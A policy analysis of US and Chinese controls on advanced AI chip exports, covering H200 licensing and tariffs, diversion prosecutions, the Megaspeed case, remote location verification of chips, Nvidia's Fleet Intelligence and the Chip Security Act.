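Trump announced that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue, but the January rule contains no such charge. Instead, he signed a proclamation on 14 January 2026 that put a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. According to Morgan Lewis, the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule. The rule and the tariff both took effect on 15 January.

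The proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies and most other domestic uses from a 25% tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the tariff as falling on products not intended for use in the United States. Every H200 bound for China incurs the tariff because Nvidia's licence requires an inspection in the United States, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in the company's annual report.

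The United States normally refunds up to 99 percent of the duty on imported goods that are later exported. This refund is called drawback, and the proclamation rules it out. An importer therefore pays $7,500 in duty on an H200 with a declared value of $30,000 and gets none of it back when the chip is shipped on to Shanghai.

The government had tried a simpler arrangement in August 2025, when it said that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. According to Fortune (2025), Kress told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation to that effect. Nvidia earned about $60 million from H20s under the August 2025 licences, so the government's share would have been about $9 million. The tariff could have raised far more. It would come to $600 million for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 if it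 applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales to China and the declared values matched the sale prices.

### Whether the government may charge for exports

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from any state. The Export Control Reform Act also bars BIS from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The 15 percent share looks open to legal challenge on both grounds.

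The Supreme Court applied the constitutional ban strictly in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). Exporters had to pay a harbour maintenance charge of 0.125 percent of their cargo's value. The government called it a fee for using the ports, but the court unanimously held that it was a tax, because the amount depended on the cargo's value and not on how much the exporter used the harbour. A 15 percent share of sales also depends on value, and BIS provides no service in return except the licence. The government could reply that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, but that argument would be stronger if they could have had the licences without agreeing.

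The tariff avoids the most direct form of this objection. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* reported in December 2025 that routing the chips through the United States would let the government treat its share as an import tariff, which the ban on export taxes does not cover. The president can also rely on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him adjust imports that threaten national security.

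However, his stated reasons fit the tariff poorly. The proclamation finds that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, yet it exempts almost all the imported chips that Americans use. The H200s that incur the tariff enter the country only because the government insists on testing them there. A court that considered the tariff's effect rather than its name could see it as a tax on exports, particularly since the proclamation denies the usual refund. Courts have tended to give presidents wide latitude under section 232, so the tariff is probably easier to defend than the revenue share. It may never be challenged in court, because the importers who pay it are best placed to sue but also want licences.

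### From application to revenue

Licences, deliveries and sales are easy to confuse in news reports, and for the H200 they differ by a factor of ten or more.

| Stage | Period or date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies applied to send to China | December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Chips that BIS approved | December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 |
| H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong | November 2026 | about 600,000 |
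| H200s reportedly delivered | by November 2026 | about 10,000 each to several companies |
| Nvidia's H200 revenue from China | quarter to late July 2026 | under $0.9 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue from all licensed Hopper chips in China | quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion |

The licence figures are public because Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released them on 19 November 2026. He used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information that the law usually keeps confidential, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the totals and some of the buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

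BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies requested. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got all the chips they requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000. Alibaba's total matches the limit of 75,000 chips per licence that The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* described in May, and Tencent's total would fit two such licences.

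All four companies are now on the Pentagon's list of businesses it links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025 and the other three in June 2026, after the approvals, although it had briefly listed those three in February. The January rule excludes military users and organisations on BIS's own lists, but it does not mention the Pentagon's list, so BIS could approve Tencent without breaking the rule. The approval is harder to reconcile with the aim of keeping advanced chips away from the Chinese military, unless BIS had better information about Tencent than the Pentagon did.

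If all 879,000 chips were H200s, they would amount to 13.9 billion TPP, more than 17 times the national cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as India. To deliver them all within the 50 percent limit, Nvidia would need to have shipped about 1.76 million H200s to American users. Both figures are approximate, because the committee's document does not list the models for each company and some of the chips were AMD's.

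Deliveries were late and small. The Next Web reported in May that no chips had shipped. In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" had shipped, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which cited a person familiar with the matter.

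Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check on the number of H200s delivered. CNA's source put the price of a server with eight H200s at about $900,000 on the unofficial Chinese market in October, three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out at about $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, one quarter's revenue of $2.4 billion would pay for 64,000 chips, and the revenue of both quarters together for fewer than 90,000, which is consistent with several deliveries of 10,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H20, so the number of H200s may be lower.

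Nvidia's reported revenue is too small to account for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At the same price, they would be worth more than $22 billion, and even at half that price the revenue would cover fewer than 180,000 of them. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or it may have booked them as sales to customers based elsewhere. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and may also be too high. American export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so properly licensed chips in a warehouse there have already passed every American check and need only Beijing's approval.

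### Why Nvidia stopped

On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

Beijing's import limits are the simplest explanation for the halt, since a seller with hundreds of thousands of chips stuck at the border has no reason to send more. Nvidia also had little to lose, since Kress had said in August that Hopper shipments reduced the company's profit margin, and even the $2.4 billion was only 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. Internal politics may have contributed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes Jensen Huang, who had left as chief executive the week before, as the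 loudest advocate of exports to China. It also reports that on the day of the halt, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls.

Nvidia had left China out of its forecast in August as well, and then sold $2.4 billion of chips there. In November Kress went further and said shipments had ended. But Nvidia can reverse that decision on its own, and the halt does not cancel the licences or bind AMD.

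### What Beijing lets Chinese companies buy

The Chinese government has controlled purchases of the H200 through meetings, private instructions and import approvals, but has never published a general ban. Most of what outsiders know about these controls comes from people who talked to reporters.

Within days of Trump's announcement in December 2025, officials from China's planning and industry ministries met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the officials asked how many H200s each company expected to need and for what, and considered tying imports to purchases of domestic chips. Geo News' *China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal* (2025) describes a plan under which a buyer would have to explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet its needs. Unlike BIS, which judges whether a buyer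 is too dangerous to have the chip, Beijing would judge whether the buyer could manage without it.

In January 2026 China reportedly agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but none had arrived by mid-May. According to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in all, but should run the finished models on Chinese processors.

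That division makes technical sense because a fast chip helps more with training a model than with running a finished one. An investment director quoted in Asia Financial's *China Firms Lobby For Nvidia's H200 But Local Chips Remain Key* said the H200 has two to three times the computing performance of the best Chinese accelerators. Beijing can therefore reserve the larger and steadier part of the market for Huawei and its rivals while China's leading developers still train on Nvidia hardware.

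Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips seems strong despite the restrictions. The unofficial price of an H200 server tripled in a year. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the American rules. At list prices the order would cost over $35 billion, several times Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips to China.

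China sets stricter limits on AI chips bought with public money. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese regulators had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. A month later, according to Asia Financial, the industry ministry added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list for the first time, giving government agencies and state-owned companies a written instruction to favour them.

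A Chinese ministry that follows these rules buys Huawei chips and never appears in a US licence application. The applications that Mast released therefore cover the companies that Beijing allows to seek foreign chips, and researchers can learn little from them about what the Chinese state itself buys. A military user could still rent compute from one of those companies, in breach of the licence conditions.

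### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable and listed preventing misuse among its aims.

The draft treats remote access differently from the American rule of November. It would cover the deployment of a restricted model overseas, but not its use through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company could need Beijing's permission to install such a model in a foreign ministry's own data centre, where no outsider can see the ministry's queries, but not to let the ministry use the same model over the internet on servers in China. The draft therefore favours arrangements that keep the model, and much information about its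 users, with Chinese companies.

Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simplified licensing. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

### Chips for the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want American chips for national AI projects, and the US government has used access to those chips to win investment and promises about security. Chip exports to both countries needed licences in 2025 because the two were in Country Group D:4.

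When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI campus there with a planned power supply of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. The Emirates promised to align its security rules more closely with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The announcement included no number of chips. Reuters, citing people familiar with a draft, reported that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies.

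The Commerce Department issued the first approvals for Gulf companies in November 2025. It allowed G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the reported draft. If each GB300 is counted as one B300 processor, the allowance came to about 1.9 billion TPP, still more than twice the national cap in the AI Diffusion Rule. In its announcement, the department named the buyers and quantities but did not set out the security requirements.

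Microsoft published more about its own chips, saying in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates and had licences for the equivalent of another 60,400, which would arrive as GB300s. If Microsoft's conversion used total processing performance (TPP), the second figure would be only about 5,600 of Nvidia's B300 processors. On that measure, G42's allowance of 35,000 would be about six times as large as Microsoft's, even though Microsoft's published figure is higher.

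AsiaOne reports that when BIS loosened its controls on the Emirates in July 2026, it also made it easier to export military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft to the country. The quantity limits in individual licences no longer restrict new purchases by the government and companies that no longer need licences for AI chips, and a congressional committee will have no licence applications for those purchases to release.

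## How chips are diverted and how their location is checked

Licence conditions bind only buyers who apply for a licence. Others get restricted chips through diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer or place that the licence or the law does not allow. American prosecutors have brought a series of diversion cases since late 2025. In most of them, a company with a plausible name orders the chips and lists a customer in a country where the sale is legal on its paperwork, but the chips then go on to China.

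### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

On 8 December 2025 a Texas court unsealed a smuggling case involving Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of the chips. More than $50 million of their funding came from China. KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in South Texas, reported that the local US attorney described Hsu's conviction as the first in an AI diversion case.

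Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of those chips reached China, less than a third of the headline figure, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for February 2026.

Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty to related charges, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers relabelled Nvidia chips with the name of a nonexistent company, and that Yuan agreed to tell inspectors not to mention China. The case became public on the day President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Exporting the chips without a licence was still a crime, but defendants can point to the change of policy. *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (Bloomberg Law, June 2026)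 reported that a Houston judge had delayed the trial in an Nvidia smuggling case and dropped his demand that prosecutors produce private White House communications about China policy.

A larger case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that is not a defendant. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the charges announced in March 2026 against Wally Liaw, the company's co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

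Super Micro's compliance staff checked the buyer's stock that August and counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers were already in China. They also allege that the conspirators prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection in December, at which Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

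Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large.

The third case is the only one of these in which officials have publicly named a state as the customer. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges on 1 October 2026 against Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the Chinese government "hundreds of millions of dollars' worth" of American AI technology. The announcement does not identify a ministry or military unit, and the charges are still allegations.

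The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Lui's company ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. At the time, exporters could send such servers to Malaysia and Singapore without a licence. Since 19 November 2026, exports to most buyers there have required one, so a false customer would now have to deceive BIS as well as the manufacturer.

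Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, but judges can impose much less. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips unlawfully (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on its Entity List in November 2026, rents out AI computing power. US officials suspect that it helped Chinese companies obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites research by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linking the company to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of that hardware, if any, went to China.

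Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It calls itself a "compliant and legal company", according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. It says BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia all inspected its operations and found no evidence of illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this account, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*. But Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that his ministry had received no evidence that Megaspeed's local subsidiary had broken Malaysian law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also defended Megaspeed, saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there.

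If an inspection counted every one of Megaspeed's chips in its Malaysian data centre, then the company had not sent those chips to China by that date. Chinese customers could still have been using them over the internet, which many companies believed was legal before the remote-access rule of November 2026. An old count also doesn't show where the chips are now. Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract in April 2026 and gave the space to another company.

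According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg has since found servers with restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had first shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, but did not name the customer. The servers are therefore evidence of diversion through Malaysia, but not yet of diversion by Megaspeed.

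The US government took more than two years to restrict Megaspeed. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) gives this chronology, taken from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce listed Megaspeed about 17 months after the visit.

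The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". People familiar with the discussions said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. Commerce has denied one reported exchange in which Bessent challenged Lutnick about the company.

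The trade explanation fits Commerce's wider record. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in July 2026 that Commerce had added no companies to the list since 9 October 2025, so the reason for the delay was probably not specific to Megaspeed. The other departments on the committee that manages the list might in principle have outvoted Commerce, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the listings, which is presumably what Bessent meant by the pen.

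The 17-month delay may have done less harm than its length suggests, because Nvidia had already decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. It is harder to judge what the company could have bought from other suppliers or through intermediaries in the meantime.

Senators asked why Commerce had not acted, and Nvidia announced stricter checks on its customers. Bessent thought new laws were unnecessary, saying, "We have all the authorities that we need."

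### How many chips reach China

Court cases give the firmest figures, but they cover only what investigators found. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, adds up the sums in four American prosecutions and gets about $974 million, but the sums measure different things. The total includes all $160 million from the Hsu case, although most of those chips were never exported. For a smaller Florida case, it includes $3.89 million in payments instead of the value of the goods. For the Super Micro case, it includes only the $510 million that prosecutors tied to a few weeks, although the alleged scheme lasted much longer.

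Researchers and journalists have tried to estimate the size of the trade. C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia processors along regional trade routes. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth had reached China in three months, citing sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used public evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

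To make the figures comparable, the last column of the table converts dollars into chips at the price Lui paid. If each of his 27 servers held the usual eight H100s, that was about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server.

| Estimate | Method | Period | Reported figure | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | Tracing individual transactions | 2022–2025 | $13.4 million | 400 |
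| Dennis | Adding up four prosecutions | Mostly 2024–2025 | $974 million | 28,000 |
| *Financial Times* | Contracts, filings and interviews | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 29,000 or more |
| Grunewald and Fist | Estimate from public evidence | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 140,000 (median) |

The conversion is rough, and the two middle figures may be too high, because newer chips cost more and buyers on China's unofficial market often pay well above list price. Even so, the gap between 400 and 140,000 comes mainly from differences in method. A researcher who follows individual shipments through trade records will miss any that smugglers mislabeled, as Hsu admitted doing. Estimating the whole trade requires assumptions about these missing shipments, and Grunewald and Fist's range is wide because those assumptions are uncertain.

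The Super Micro case makes the lowest estimates hard to believe, at least for 2025. If the allegations are true, one group sent $510 million of servers to China in a few weeks. Allowing for the higher price of the B200s among them, the servers contained around 10,000 chips, as many as Grunewald and Fist's lower bound for all smuggling in 2024. The highest estimates, of several hundred thousand chips a year, would require many groups of that size, and prosecutors have so far described only one.

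In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. At eight chips each, those 74 servers would hold 592 chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 32 million. That is more than two and a half times the amount a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need a licence.

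### What inspectors can see

BIS has few people to look for diverted chips. Its agents investigate alongside the FBI and other agencies, and the Justice Department prosecutes. BIS relies mainly on export control officers posted to embassies and consulates to carry out checks abroad. It had about a dozen in 2024, and one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave the whole agency about $191 million for fiscal 2025, well under half the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme.

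In an end-use check, an officer visits the buyer, looks for the goods and asks how the buyer uses them. The officer needs the host government's cooperation. Singaporean police joined the visit to Megaspeed and are running their own investigation, but they say that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A company there can therefore break American law without necessarily breaking local law.

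Checking a sample of servers can work well if the test reliably tells a real server from a dummy. Suppose a buyer has sent one server in ten to China and put a dummy in its place. If an inspector tests *n* servers at random, the probability of missing every dummy is about 0.9^*n*, which is 12 percent for 20 servers and less than 1 percent for 44. The inspector would need to test only one server if all of them were dummies.

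The visitors in the Super Micro case allegedly faced thousands of dummy servers, so a larger sample would not have helped. They needed a test that a dummy would fail, such as switching on a server and querying its chips for their identity. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers is much weaker, because someone who can build a replica can also put a serial number on it.

Even a good inspection shows only where the chips are on that day, and a buyer with advance notice may be able to bring them back in time. The inspector also cannot see who is using a server remotely. To find out, BIS would need the data centre's contracts and access records, and a customer named in a contract may be acting for someone else.

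### Measuring distance by time

A remote check can be repeated every day and needs no visit. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a signal within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the sender. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and every router on the way adds a delay.

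Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km a millisecond, so a cautious inspector would use that speed to calculate the limit unless they know the whole route is fibre.

| Round-trip time | Limit if the signal uses fibre | Limit at the speed of light in air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

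Suppose a data centre's operator says that its chips are in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. The nearest part of China's main territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland at either speed. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side. Landmarks in several cities can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

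A fast reply is strong evidence of a chip's location, but a slow one proves very little, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur may reply slowly when the network is busy or its traffic is routed through another country. An inspector can treat repeated slow or missing replies as a reason to visit.

The check also depends on the reply coming from the right chip. If any computer could produce the reply, a machine in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Designers prevent this by building a secret key into each chip. The landmark sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the landmark checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. A dummy server cannot produce the signature as long as the key stays secret.

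A successful check therefore shows that a particular chip was within a certain distance at a certain moment, but not who was using it. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of a data centre that rents a server first to an authorised customer and then to somebody else. The server stays in the same room, so the check gives the same result both times.

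### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Some Nvidia customers already use a software version of such a check. Nvidia introduced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program installed on the customer's servers reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia can use this data and network delays to estimate roughly where the chips are.

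The tool was voluntary at first. Nvidia then reportedly required it of Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official cloud partners, which gives them better access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to answer questions from House committees, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence of all "neocloud" providers (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that customers will be able to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

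The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips from all makers that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide. Nvidia has not said how many chips the affected companies own, so the share of their chips that the tool covers is unknown.

Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It includes a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine only on the two newer generations, so it offers weaker evidence for the H100s and H200s in most of the American prosecutions. It does not support the older A100, which appears in the Florida and California cases.

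A customer who means to divert chips can decline to install the program or remove it later, so the requirement works only if Nvidia notices that the program is missing and responds. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure, penalty or start date. Nvidia could refuse further sales, which would be a strong sanction against a cloud company because it will soon lose business if it cannot buy the next generation of chips. Refusing sales would have little effect on a shell company that plans to order only once.

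Nvidia has also told neocloud customers to limit Chinese clients to 49 percent of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. This limit would keep a Chinese company from becoming the primary user under BIS's older test, but would not necessarily keep it below the threshold in the new remote-access rule. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose the companies that buy its chips so that governments can help stop illegal re-exports.

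### What the Chip Security Act would require

Fleet Intelligence is a company policy that Nvidia can change, and it does not apply to AMD or other makers. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills now attached to the defence bill, would legally require some form of monitoring. Eastland reports that the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced AI chips to have a mechanism that tracks their location or monitors the owner's inventory and can prevent diversion to countries such as China.

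The act leaves the choice of mechanism largely open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, lists three options in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals that a chip sends about its location when it comes online. The alleged conspirators in the Super Micro case staged dummies for inspections and supplied false statements about the end user. A signed signal from the chip would be much harder to fake. If Commerce accepts only inspections and company statements, the act could add paperwork without preventing the kind of diversion that prosecutors described.

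In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training and a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could "of course" meet the bill's requirement, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about this.

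Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Nvidia's own product supports his basic point that location checks are feasible. It offers approximate locations for more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia plans to use it in government audits, so the company can hardly argue otherwise. The industry has a stronger case on reliability. Nobody has published a test of how well these tools resist an owner determined to defeat them, and chips already in use may lack the hardware for a secure version.

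Some proposals go beyond checking location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that American legislators have suggested that chips should allow remote disabling if an adversary uses them illegally. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence to operate before it could connect. Nvidia opposes such features, arguing in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them.

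This objection is strong against a remote off switch, since an attacker who gained control of it could shut down hospitals or banks. It is weaker against a location check, because signing a random number gives the landmark no control over the chip and need not reveal anything about the customer's work. Fleet Intelligence is somewhat riskier because it also collects other data about the machines and sends it to Nvidia, but the program only reads data, and customers can examine its code.

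Chinese officials object to both kinds of feature. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking in exported chips. Officials have since warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. The warnings suit Beijing's policy of favouring domestic chips, and Nvidia says its products contain no secret tracking devices. The concern is still reasonable, because a government that installs monitored chips in a defence ministry's data centre lets an American company learn roughly where the centre is and how many chips it holds, and American authorities could demand that information.

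Friendly governments have the same reason to hesitate. Nvidia's November requirement applies to neoclouds, so it does not appear to cover a ministry that buys its own servers. The Chip Security Act applies to exported chips regardless of who owns them, so it could cover the ministry, depending on how the Commerce Department writes the rules. American officials might then have better records of some states' computing power than those states publish themselves.

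## What governments publish about the computing power they buy

Governments usually leave some public record when they buy computing power, because they are spending public money. How much detail the record contains depends mainly on how they get the computing power. A ministry that buys a supercomputer has to describe the machine to bidders, but one that subscribes to an AI company's service may not know which chips the company uses.

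### Ways of getting compute and the records they leave

Governments leave the fullest record when they buy a machine outright. The buyer publishes a tender, and later an award notice that names the supplier and usually gives the price. For example, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a Center for a New American Security index of 185 government-backed AI projects, lists a €25 million machine in Montpellier, France, with 112 AMD MI300A chips. But many tenders specify only a level of performance and let bidders choose the chips. Award notices are also published before delivery, so they don't show whether the machine arrived or who used it.

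The public record is less complete when a supplier shares the cost. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced two AMD machines for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It chose one, Discovery, through competitive procurement and presented the other, Lux, as the first of a new kind of partnership. OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs Lux, says AMD is paying part of the cost and will use some of the machine's time for its own development and testing. A budget line for Lux would therefore show only the government's share of the cost and omit the machine time AMD gets in return.

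Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, wants a centre with 100,000 GPUs. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) describes a notice about the project on the federal procurement website. The laboratory expects private investors to put at least $6 billion into the first phase. If they do, one of the largest public research machines in the world might barely appear in the federal budget.

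A government can also subsidise a pool of chips that it doesn't own. India invites cloud companies to offer chips at an hourly price and pays part of the bill for approved start-ups and researchers. The records show the suppliers, their rates and how many chips they offer, but not how many hours customers use. In South Korea, SK Telecom leads a group that developed a language model under a government programme. CNAS reports that the company trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s that it had bought itself, so a search of government purchases would miss them.

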